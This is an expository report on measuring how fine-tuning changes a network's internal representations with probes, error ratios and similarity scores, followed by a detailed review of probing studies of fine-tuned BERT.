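# Comparing Fine-Tuned and Frozen Pretrained Networks Layer by Layer

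## How probes compare a fine-tuned network with its frozen original

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. It changes the network's outputs, which anyone can test from outside, and the intermediate values it computes to produce them, which are harder to interpret. To study these internal changes, researchers commonly keep an untouched copy of the original network, give both copies the same inputs, and train small classifiers called probes to predict some property of the input from each copy's intermediate values. If the probes make fewer mistakes on the fine-tuned copy, the property has become easier to extract at that point in the network, and if they make more, it has become harder. Researchers have applied this comparison to networks for language, images, brain recordings and robot control. Much of the difficulty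 is in making the two measurements comparable.

### Layers, activations and two rounds of training

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the resulting list, called its activations, to the next layer. For one input, a layer's activations form a vector h with d entries, where d is typically a few hundred to several thousand.

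Many of these networks are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or small patches of an image) and compute a separate vector for each token. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward module, which processes each token on its own. Both modules add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and a layer's "output" usually means this total. Since networks differ in depth, researchers often give a layer's position as its relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

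*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) describes the usual two stages of training a language model. A large network first gains general linguistic knowledge from massive collections of text, which is called pretraining, and then gains task-specific knowledge from labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them to improve the network's outputs on the task. The frozen network keeps the pretrained weights and is the baseline for the comparisons below.

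### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe at layer k computes softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the layer's activations h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and converts the result into a probability for each class. Training the probe adjusts W and b but not the network, so Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

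In ResNet-50, an image classifier, linear probe error on held-out images fell almost without reversals, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, because a linear probe measures only the information that a weighted sum can extract, and later layers put more of it in that form. The fine-tuned and frozen copies receive identical inputs. A lower probe error after fine-tuning therefore means that the layers either discard less of the input or put more of it in a form the probe can use, but the error does not show which.

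*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" when a linear probe extracts it from a frozen pretrained model. A stricter definition is more useful for comparisons and counts a property as decodable from a layer only if a probe predicts it better than chance and better than suitable controls. Even then, the network may not use the property to produce its output.

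### The procedure

For one feature, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Collect inputs with known labels for the feature, and set some aside as held-out items on which no probe trains.
2. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations at the same layer, and at the same place inside that layer.
3. Reduce each input's many token vectors to one vector by the same rule. This step is called pooling.
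4. Train one probe on each network's vectors, with the same type of probe, the same number of training labels, and the same method for setting the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.
5. Compute each probe's error on the held-out items, then repeat for every layer.

A mismatch at any of these steps can look like an effect of fine-tuning. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on unmodified networks, averaging over the content tokens and fitting linear classifiers. In one vision transformer, a probe on the last layer's residual stream classified a set of pet photographs with 85.4% accuracy, and a probe on the feedforward activations inside the same layer was 4.5 percentage points more accurate. Moving the probe therefore reduced the error from 14.6%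 to 10.1%, a ratio of 0.69 (calculated here, not in the paper), without any fine-tuning.

The choice of pooling can also change the size of a measured gain. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, decoded the positions of drawn figures from the image network DINOv3. Switching from the network's single summary token to the average over image patches raised the R² for small animals from 0.87 to 0.91 but lowered it for people from 0.89 to 0.77.

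A fair comparison also uses the same number of labels to train each probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracks a probe for the truth of statements across the training of OLMo-3, an open language model, and plots its error at 1,000 labels and at 1,000,000 labels as separate curves. Comparing a point on one curve with a point on the other would confound the effect of training the network with the effect of training the probe on more labels. With only 1,000 training items and a layer of 4,096 dimensions, an unpenalised linear probe can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so only its error on held-out data is informative.

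### The probe error ratio

Write e_tuned(ℓ, f) for the held-out error of a probe for feature f at layer ℓ of the fine-tuned network, and e_frozen(ℓ, f) for the error at the same layer of the frozen one. The probe error ratio is

R(ℓ, f) = e_tuned(ℓ, f) / e_frozen(ℓ, f).

A value below 1 means that the feature is more decodable after fine-tuning, and a value above 1 that it is less so.

Most studies report the difference in accuracy instead, and the two measures can rank the same results differently. Suppose accuracy rises by five points for each of two features, from 90% to 95% for the first and from 60% to 65% for the second. For the first, error falls from 10% to 5%, so the ratio is 0.50 and fine-tuning removed half the mistakes. For the second, error falls from 40% to 35%, so the ratio is 0.875. The ratio is the better measure when features or layers start from very different error rates,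 as is normal when comparing layers.

The logarithm of the error ratio R is safer to average than R itself. A doubling of error (R = 2) and a halving (R = 0.5) are equal and opposite changes, but their average ratio is 1.25, which suggests that error increased overall. Their natural logarithms, +0.69 and −0.69, average to zero.

Some features are quantities, such as the position of an object, and the probe is then a regression. Its usual score is R², the share of the feature's variance that the probe accounts for (the symbol has nothing to do with the ratio R). The natural error is 1 − R², and the ratio becomes

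R(ℓ, f) = (1 − R²_tuned) / (1 − R²_frozen).

Each 1 − R² is a mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels. Both networks are evaluated on the same held-out items, so dividing one 1 − R² by the other cancels the variance and leaves a ratio of two mean squared errors. Halving every error gives a ratio of 0.25, because the errors are squared. A regression ratio therefore does not belong on the same axis as a classification ratio.

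The ratio of the fine-tuned network's probe errors to the frozen network's is unreliable for features that the frozen network already represents well, because the denominator is close to zero and a few items can change the ratio considerably. Suppose the frozen network's probe makes 20 errors on 1,000 held-out items and the fine-tuned network's makes 26. The ratio is 1.3, apparently a 30% deterioration. If the two counts are treated as independent, the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.29, and a 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.73 to 2.3. With 200 and 260 errors, the ratio is still 1.3, but the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 1.5 and excludes 1. A paired test is better because both probes are tested on the same items, and only the items on which they disagree provide evidence of a difference. If both probes get the same 15 items wrong in the smaller example, the comparison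 depends on 5 errors against 11. If each probe were equally likely to be the one that was wrong on each of these 16 items, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

The ratio's other weakness is that chance-level error limits how high it can go. For a binary feature with equally common values, guessing gives 50% error, so a refitted probe's error should not settle much above that even if fine-tuning has erased the feature. The largest possible ratio is therefore 0.5 / e_frozen. Complete loss gives a ratio of 1.67 if the frozen error was 30%, but 25 if it was 2%. Ranking features by ratio would make the second loss look fifteen times as large, although both features are entirely gone. Unbalanced labels lower the limit further. If 90% of items share one label, always guessing that label gives 10% error, so a frozen error of 8% can rise by a factor of only 1.25.

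A simple remedy is to print the two raw errors beside every ratio. When fine-tuning weakens a feature, it also helps to report how far the error has risen towards chance, as the fraction (e_tuned − e_frozen) / (e_chance − e_frozen). This equals 1 when the feature is completely lost, whatever the frozen network's error. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* scales its scores in a similar way, placing the frozen network's result on a scale from 0 (a randomly initialised network) to 1 (full fine-tuning).

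### Refitted and transferred probes

So far each network has had its own probe. The one trained on the fine-tuned network's activations is called a refitted probe, and it measures whether the feature is still linearly available anywhere in the layer. Researchers can also take the probe they trained on the frozen network and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. This transferred probe measures whether the feature still lies along the direction the probe learned from the frozen network.

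A short derivation shows how far apart these can be. Let the probe on the frozen network score an input by w·h + b, and suppose fine-tuning has changed the layer by an invertible linear map, so that every activation vector h becomes h' = Ah. Choose new probe weights w' = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

w'·h' + b = wᵀA⁻¹Ah + b = w·h + b.

Every input receives the same score as before. The map from w to w' pairs each probe on the old layer with one on the new layer, so probes on the two layers can compute the same set of scoring functions. An unregularised refitted probe therefore finds an equally good solution, its held-out error does not change, and R = 1. The same holds if the activations also shift by a constant, because b can cancel the shift. Lee and Kondor (2026) state the general form in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If h' = g(h) for an invertible affine map g (a linear map plus a shift), then a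 probe f on h has the counterpart f∘g⁻¹ on h'.

The transferred probe keeps w, so its score on the new layer is wᵀAh + b = (Aᵀw)·h + b. This is the same as reading the old layer along the direction Aᵀw. If Aᵀw = w, the probe loses no accuracy. If A swaps two coordinates and the feature lay along one of them, the probe now reads the other and may do no better than guessing. If A reverses the sign of every activation and b is zero, every score changes sign, and a probe with 2% error now has 98%. This ratio of 49 exceeds the cap of 25 because the cap applies only to a probe that can be refitted to the new layer.

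Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if such a map A transforms a layer's activations and the next layer's weights change by A⁻¹, the network's output stays the same. Lee and Kondor prove a converse for the last hidden layer: under mild conditions, if two networks have identical output scores, an invertible linear map connects their final activations. A transferred probe's accuracy can therefore collapse even though the network's behaviour has not changed.

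The derivation assumes an unregularised probe. If A shrinks the feature's direction a hundredfold, the compensating weights must be a hundred times longer, and a penalty on their squared length grows ten-thousandfold, so a regularised probe may fit worse. Rotations and shifts don't cause this problem, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) note in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, because a rotation preserves the length of the weights. The derivation also covers only linear, invertible change. A map that collapses a direction destroys the information along it, and a nonlinear change can make a feature unreadable to a linear probe without destroying it.

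Fine-tuning does move features in practice. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for safety-relevant properties on two chat models and applied them unchanged after routine updates to the models. Duan measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, did so in 43%. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so in most cases the signal was still present but had moved.

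Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found what looks like the opposite. In four families of language model, further training rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC of transferred probes on the XSTest prompt set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The algebra above suggests why: a probe's score depends only on the component of h along w, so movement perpendicular to w doesn't change it. If rotation were the only source of loss, a 30-degree turn would leave 87% of the separation between the classes. On the four models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. The two papers' results probably conflict less than their titles imply. Duan's steadiest probe, with large drops in 7.9% of cases, also used XSTest, while probes for private information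 had drops that large in 57%.

The two kinds of probe measure different things, so their results for the same network can differ. For the reasoning-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, Tsatsos reports an AUC of 0.908 before the extra training and, after it, 0.897 with the transferred probe and 0.930 with the refitted one. Taking 1 − AUC as the error, the error rose to 1.12 times its original value with the transferred probe and fell to 0.76 times that value with the refitted one. Tsatsos does not compute these ratios, and the transferred probe's change is within its margin of error.

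The accuracy gap between the transferred and refitted probes does not measure how much of a change is mere movement. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a language model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using probes to decode which item in the prompt belonged to which name. (They call the transferred probe "frozen", which does not refer to the frozen network.) Accuracy began at 0.864 and fell to 0.714 for the transferred probe and 0.792 for the refitted one. Error rates therefore rose by factors of 2.1 and 1.5, which are calculated here and not reported in the paper. The refitted probe's loss could reflect erased information or a nonlinear rearrangement, and Ravulapalli and Chadha state that the gap does not separate rotation from information loss.

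### Controls

A probe has its own trainable parameters, and even an untrained network transforms its input in fairly rich ways. Either can produce low probe error that isn't due to anything the network learned.

Probing a randomly initialised network, which has the same layers but untrained weights, checks how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the architecture rather than training. Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone cut probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Kutluozen and colleagues also found a strong random baseline in their October 2026 test of DINOv3. They drew 10,000 synthetic scenes in each of two visual styles, with four people and two animals at known positions, and trained regressions to predict the 12 position coordinates from the network's 768-number summary of each image. The R² was 0.91 with pretrained weights and 0.66 with random weights, so regressions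 on the untrained network's summaries still explained about two thirds of the variance in position.

Kutluozen and colleagues obtained those two figures by tuning the probe's penalty separately for each set of weights. With one fixed penalty for both, they obtained 0.88 for the pretrained weights and 0.33 for the random ones. Comparing 0.88 with 0.66 would mix the two protocols. The random network's activations have 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones, so a fixed penalty constrains its probe much more strongly. This is the regularisation problem from the derivation, in real data. The ratio of unexplained variance for pretrained over random weights is 0.26 with tuned penalties and 0.18 with the fixed one, though the paper reports neither ratio. "The same regularisation" in a probe comparison should therefore mean the same method of tuning the penalty, not necessarily the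 same penalty value.

Baselines matter most for the easiest properties. Raw pixels from the same scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32, gave an R² of 0.995, higher than any of the trained networks. The random version of ResNet-50 also beat the pretrained one, 0.95 to 0.93, but Kutluozen and colleagues exclude ResNet-50 from their counts because its untrained normalisation settings make it a doubtful control. In DINOv3, pretraining helped most with the small animals. With the fixed penalty, the score for animals' positions rose from 0.17 with random weights to 0.87 after pretraining, while the score for people's positions rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

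Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked probes with a control task, which keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with random ones that only the probe could learn. For parts of speech, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes giving each distinct word one random tag and relabelling the whole corpus with those tags, so that "walk" has the same arbitrary tag wherever it occurs. A probe that does well on this task is memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still defines it this way. It can reveal differences that accuracy alone does not show. Hewitt and Liang found that the second layer of ELMo, an early language network, tagged parts of speech about as accurately as a random baseline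 but with much higher selectivity.

Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the control task gives every word a single tag, even a word like "love", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The ideal solver therefore only memorises, and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the premise that only the probe can learn the random labels. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the experimenters swapped a pretrained network for a random one, so it depends on the activations as well. If fine-tuning changes how easily a layer supports memorising, control accuracy will differ between the two copies, so researchers should run the control on both.

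Repeating an experiment reduces the risk that its result depends on a chance choice of probe training items, random labels, or fine-tuning run. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten reshufflings of the labels across three trained copies of each network, and gave the control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. On a parity task with a baseline of 0.5000, average control accuracy stayed between 0.4980 and 0.5020, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. A claim about fine-tuning in general requires several fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, not just repeated probes.

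The choice of probing data also affects the comparison. Zhu and colleagues observe that fine-tuning uses data similar to what the network will process in use, whereas probing datasets usually come from elsewhere and target one specific ability. A network fine-tuned on film reviews may process them differently from news reports, so a probe for verb tense may get worse on one but not the other. Testing on both shows how far the change extends beyond film reviews. The denominator of the ratio also depends on the probing data. Before any further training of the network, the probes that Tsatsos trained on XSTest had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out XSTest prompts and 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from another benchmark.

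### Measures that need no labels

Probes detect changes only in features that someone has labelled. Representational similarity scores compare the two networks' activations directly, without labels. Let X and Y be tables of activations from the frozen and fine-tuned networks for the same n inputs, with one row per input and each column centred on zero.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes how dissimilar every pair of inputs is within X, does the same within Y, and correlates the two n-by-n tables. The tables can also show that fine-tuning has drawn two groups of inputs together, even when no label distinguishes the groups and so no probe would detect the change.

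Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also starts from similarities between pairs of inputs, measured as inner products. In its linear form, Kornblith and colleagues give it as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall scaling, but it does respond to the stretching of single directions. If a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and fine-tuning stretches one of them tenfold, every unregularised refitted probe has a ratio of exactly 1, while CKA falls to 0.71. Harvey and colleagues connect the two kinds of measure. They prove that linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of X and Y, over random targets and with a penalty on the readout weights, so it summarises a great many probes at once.

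Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, usually with both first scaled to the same overall size. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes it as penalising differences in shape, whereas CKA penalises differences in alignment. Procrustes distance is the stricter measure. According to Harvey and colleagues, a small Procrustes distance implies that the best linear readouts differ little on average, but similar readouts do not imply a small distance. Procrustes distance can therefore detect a change in shape that barely affects the average readout.

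None of these scores replaces a probe, because directions with large variance dominate them. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, and fine-tuning sets the smaller one to zero. A probe for a feature carried only by that coordinate falls to chance, yet the CKA between the original and fine-tuned layers is 0.99995.

### A worked example

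This example, with invented figures, uses a 12-layer language network fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The probes predict two binary features, each with equally common values: sentiment (positive or negative), which is the new task, and tense (past or present), which the task does not need. Each refitted probe is tested on the same 2,000 held-out sentences in both networks, and errors are in per cent.

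| Layer | Sentiment, frozen | Sentiment, fine-tuned | R | Tense, frozen | Tense, fine-tuned | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 1.01 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 32.0 | 31.7 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 0.98 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 0.96 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
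| 7 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 2.50 |
| 11 | 18.5 | 7.4 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 3.50 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 0.35 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 4.20 |

Fine-tuning makes sentiment steadily easier to decode from the middle of the network upwards, and tense harder. The first clear gain in sentiment is at layer 7, a relative depth of 0.58, and the first clear loss of tense is at layer 9, a relative depth of 0.75, although both changes appear to begin at layer 6 in the table. At layer 7, the sentiment probe's errors fall from 440 to 352, a ratio of 0.80 that is well outside chance. The tense probe's errors rise from 40 to 48 at the same layer, a ratio of 1.20 that is well within chance. At layer 8 they rise from 44 to 62, and this ratio of 1.41 falls just short of the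 usual 95% standard when the counts are treated as independent. The later change in tense may be due only to its small error counts.

At layer 12, accuracy fell by 16 points for tense and rose by 13 for sentiment, although the error ratios of 4.20 and 0.35 make the tense change look much larger. Chance error for tense is 50%, so its ratio at this layer is capped at 50 / 5 = 10, and the rise in error from 5% to 21% is (21 − 5) / (50 − 5), or 36%, of the way to chance. Judging how bad that is requires the tense error of a randomly initialised copy of the network at the same layer, which the table doesn't include. If that error were 35%, the fine-tuned network would still hold a good part of what pretraining had added. If it were 22%, almost all of that advantage would be gone, although a probe could still recover the tense of roughly four sentences in five.

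## BERT trained to parse, infer and answer questions

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison early, when researchers knew a good deal about what pretrained language networks encode but much less about how fine-tuning changes it. It used BERT-base, a language network with 12 layers, each of which represents every token with 768 numbers. BERT had been pretrained to guess masked words and to judge whether two sentences were consecutive.

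They fine-tuned it separately on three tasks. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows logically from another, and has about 433,000 sentence pairs. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the network must mark where in the passage the answer starts and ends. Dependency parsing means linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation. They included parsing as a contrast, because earlier probing had suggested that pretrained BERT already held much of the information a parser needs. The networks learned their tasks well, with 83.3% accuracy on MNLI, an F1 score of 89.2 on SQuAD, and 96.3% of words correctly linked and labelled in parsing. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predictions that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the predictions include.)

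### Edge probes

An edge probe receives the vectors for one or two marked spans of a sentence and predicts a label for them. For example, if "fed" and "cat" are marked in "She fed the cat", the dependency probe should predict "object". The probes here were small two-layer networks, so they could extract more than a linear probe can.

The eight features were parts of speech, constituents (whether a stretch of text is a noun phrase, a verb phrase or something else), dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), proto-roles (attributes of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose) and relations (for example, between an object and its destination). The table gives each probe's error as 100 minus F1, with its ratio to the frozen network's error in brackets. The ratios are calculated here from the two-decimal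 scores in Merchant and colleagues' preprint. "Embeddings only" is a probe on BERT's input vectors, before any layer has added context, and "random" is a probe on an untrained BERT.

| Feature | Frozen | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Embeddings only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 2.47 | 2.64 (1.07) | 3.99 (1.62) | 2.69 (1.09) | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Constituents | 15.65 | 17.83 (1.14) | 15.57 (0.99) | 11.30 (0.72) | 28.5 | 39.8 |
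| Dependencies | 4.55 | 5.06 (1.11) | 7.04 (1.55) | 4.37 (0.96) | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Entities | 3.81 | 4.15 (1.09) | 4.77 (1.25) | 4.43 (1.16) | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 7.13 | 7.49 (1.05) | 10.03 (1.41) | 7.63 (1.07) | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Coreference | 4.28 | 4.77 (1.11) | 5.12 (1.20) | 5.50 (1.29) | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| Proto-roles | 15.39 | 16.06 (1.04) | 15.79 (1.03) | 16.56 (1.08) | 22.0 | 27.6 |
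| Relations | 20.50 | 21.25 (1.04) | 20.87 (1.02) | 23.03 (1.12) | 41.2 | 61.0 |

(The preprint and the published version give the two baselines for constituents in opposite order. The table follows the published version, where the untrained network is the worse of the two, as it is for the other seven features.)

Merchant and colleagues describe most of these changes as small, and in F1 points they are. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered the part-of-speech score from 97.53 to 96.01. But the error, measured as the shortfall from 100, rose from 2.47 to 3.99, which is 1.62 times as large. If the scores were plain accuracies, the frozen network's probe would mistag 247 words in 10,000 and the fine-tuned network's probe 399. Some of the frozen network's error presumably comes from bad labels in the data, which no probe can overcome, so the avoidable error probably grew by a larger factor.

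The ratio is useful for someone building a part-of-speech tagger on top of the SQuAD network, since the tagger would make about 60% more mistakes, but the baselines better show whether BERT has forgotten its grammar. For parts of speech, SQuAD training moved the error 11% of the way from the frozen network to the untrained one. The largest losses by this kind of measure are in semantic roles after SQuAD training and coreference after parsing training, each about 21% of the way from the frozen network to the embeddings. Even in these cases, roughly four fifths of what BERT's layers add to the bare word vectors is still decodable, which supports the paper's conclusion that there was no catastrophic forgetting.

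Some of the table is noise. Merchant and colleagues put the variation at ±0.5 points between probe trainings, ±0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint, and ±1.0 between pretraining runs. Thirteen of the 24 changes are no larger than 0.7 points. For parts of speech, 0.7 points is 28% of the frozen error, so any ratio between 0.72 and 1.28 might be chance, while for relations the range is only 0.97 to 1.03. The parsing network's ratio of 1.12 for relations is therefore better supported than its 1.16 for entities. (A single figure for all eight features is crude, and is probably too wide for parts of speech.)

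The changes that clearly exceed the noise differ by task. Parsing training raised constituents from 84.35 to 88.70, a ratio of 0.72, and made relations, coreference and proto-roles somewhat harder to decode. Merchant and colleagues suggest that training strengthens information about phrases because it helps with parsing, while features of meaning contribute less and partly fade. After SQuAD training, the probes did worse on parts of speech, dependencies and semantic roles, but constituents held steady for reasons that aren't obvious. MNLI training made all eight features slightly harder to decode, though six of the eight losses are within the noise.

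Merchant and colleagues cite behavioural studies in which networks fine-tuned on MNLI judged sentence pairs by shortcuts, such as how many words the two sentences share. The small MNLI losses in the table make it unlikely that fine-tuning destroyed the grammatical features and left only the shortcuts. The features were still decodable, so the networks apparently did not rely on them.

### One number for twelve layers

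These ratios describe all the layers together, because the edge probe's input was a weighted sum of the activations at every layer, with weights learned alongside its other parameters. This setup can test whether BERT keeps a feature at all, but it hides losses in individual layers, because the probe can still recover from lower layers a feature that is missing from the top ones. When Merchant and colleagues ran edge probes on the last layer alone, they did find linguistic information weakened there.

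In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) warn against using the learned weights to judge which layers encode each feature. If one layer's activations are much smaller than the others', the probe gives that layer a large weight just to bring them up to scale. An earlier study had concluded from the weights that XLNet, a contemporary of BERT, relied heavily on its input embeddings, but those embeddings are far smaller than the activations of later layers.

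Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer of BERT separately, before and after MNLI training. They measured description length, a metric from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version used here, the probe trains on increasingly large portions of the data, and the description length is the sum of its prediction losses along the way. A feature that takes more examples to extract needs more bits, even if the final accuracy is the same.

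After MNLI training, the description length for dependencies at layer 8, the frozen network's best layer, rose from 73.3 to 82.2 thousand bits, or 12%. At layer 12 it rose from 101.1 to 114.6 thousand, or 13%. It also rose by 4% to 8% at every layer from 1 to 7, so the training seems to have made dependencies slightly harder to extract at almost every layer. (These percentages are this report's calculations.) Merchant and colleagues also used description-length probes and reported minimal differences for most features. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since their own edge-probe error for dependencies rose by 11% after MNLI training.

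Fine-tuning disturbs the top layers of some networks much more than others. At XLNet's last layer, the same MNLI training raised the code length for dependencies from 154.1 to 362.5 thousand bits, a factor of 2.35. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that XLNet's upper layers already held less linguistic information and so were more open to change.

### Structural probes, layer by layer

Merchant and colleagues also used structural probes, and they did run these on each layer. A structural probe tests whether the geometry of a layer matches the grammatical tree of the sentence. In "the dog chased a cat", the root of the tree is "chased", with "dog" and "cat" hanging from it and "the" hanging from "dog". The depth of "the" is therefore 2, and its distance from "cat" is 3 steps. The probe learns a matrix B, here with 512 rows and 768 columns, such that

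depth of word i ≈ (Bhᵢ)ᵀ(Bhᵢ)

distance from word i to word j ≈ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)),

with a separate B for each of the two quantities. Both expressions are squared lengths after a linear transformation. The probe therefore succeeds only if some linear view of the layer places words that are close in the tree close together in space. An edge probe for dependencies has an easier job, because the experimenter has already told it which two words to look at.

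One way to score the predictions is by their rank correlation with the true depths or distances. The other is to check whether the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, or to build a tree from the smallest predicted distances and count how many of the true links it contains.

After BERT was trained to parse, the probes improved on both scores from about layer 5 upwards. After training on MNLI or SQuAD, the correlations barely changed, except for small drops at the last layer. Merchant and colleagues reported larger drops in root accuracy and in the share of correct links. These decoded scores are more sensitive than the correlations because a slight shift in two nearly equal distances can change which link goes into the tree while barely affecting the ranking of all the distances.

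This choice of score partly explains why Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, disputed Merchant and colleagues' description of fine-tuning as "conservative". They fine-tuned BERT on six tasks, five times each, and trained structural probes on layer 7 at 30 points during every run. Dependency and constituency parsing both strengthened the tree structure within the first few checkpoints. The share of correct links fell by around 12 points at the start of training on semantic role labelling and declined steadily during training on question answering. The correlations for distance stayed fairly stable in both cases, so the two papers agree on that measure.

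Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' most surprising result was that fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, a grammatical task, weakened BERT's encoding of grammatical trees on all four of their scores. They suggest that most English words have one preferred tag and that neighbouring words usually determine the tag for the others, so a tagger has little use for the whole tree. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken a feature that is linguistically related to the new task.

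### Where the activations change

Merchant and colleagues also compared the activations directly, using representational similarity analysis with cosine similarities between 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences. A score of 1 means that the layer arranges the tokens as it did before fine-tuning. To reduce the influence of any single pretraining run, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on all three tasks, and averaged the scores.

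The parsing network began to differ from the frozen one at layers 4 to 5, about where the structural probes began to improve. The SQuAD network stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged. The MNLI network changed least. Only its top layers changed noticeably, and its similarity to the original was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The last layer is a special case because its form depends on the output. The MNLI classifier takes its input from a single summary token, while the other two tasks need an output for every word.

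All three networks changed more towards the top. Weaker gradients in the lower layers may be part of the reason, but the changes began at different layers depending on the task, so layer position can't be the whole explanation.

These results are hard to reconcile with the edge probes. The SQuAD network's first seven layers hardly changed by the similarity measure, and the edge probe could use them, yet its part-of-speech probe made 1.62 times as many errors as the frozen network's. The frozen network's probe may have got some of its accuracy from the upper layers. The lower layers may also have changed in low-variance directions that barely affect the similarity score but that a probe may depend on. The small rises in description length at BERT's lower layers after MNLI point to the second explanation, though they come from a different task.

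### Freezing and truncating layers

Fine-tuning can change a layer without improving the network's performance. To find out which changes were necessary, Merchant and colleagues froze the word embeddings and the bottom k layers at their pretrained weights, fine-tuned everything above, and measured task performance for each k.

Performance on MNLI held up until even the last two layers were frozen. On SQuAD, it dropped significantly once three or fewer layers were free to change. On parsing, it fell faster and with fewer layers frozen. The similarity scores put the tasks in the same order, but they can't show whether the changes in a layer are necessary. With the lower layers frozen, the network still learned MNLI and SQuAD about as well as before, so any small changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes there are not necessary for those tasks, though they may still be useful in a network where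 they occur.

If a partially frozen network succeeds with only its top three layers trainable, the task may need little adjustment, or those layers may already have contained helpful features from pretraining. Merchant and colleagues distinguished these explanations by removing the upper layers and fine-tuning the rest. The bottom three layers performed comparably to the full network on MNLI, and the bottom five did on SQuAD, but parsing needed more. They conclude that most MNLI examples require only shallow processing, even though inference in general can be arbitrarily hard.

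A good parser required changes deep into the network, even though the dependency edge probe scored 95.45 on the frozen network. Merchant and colleagues suspect that working out a whole tree takes several successive layers. The edge probe's easier task probably contributes too, since the probe is given the right pairs of words and a parser has to find them. High probe accuracy on a frozen network can therefore overstate how close that network is to doing the corresponding task.

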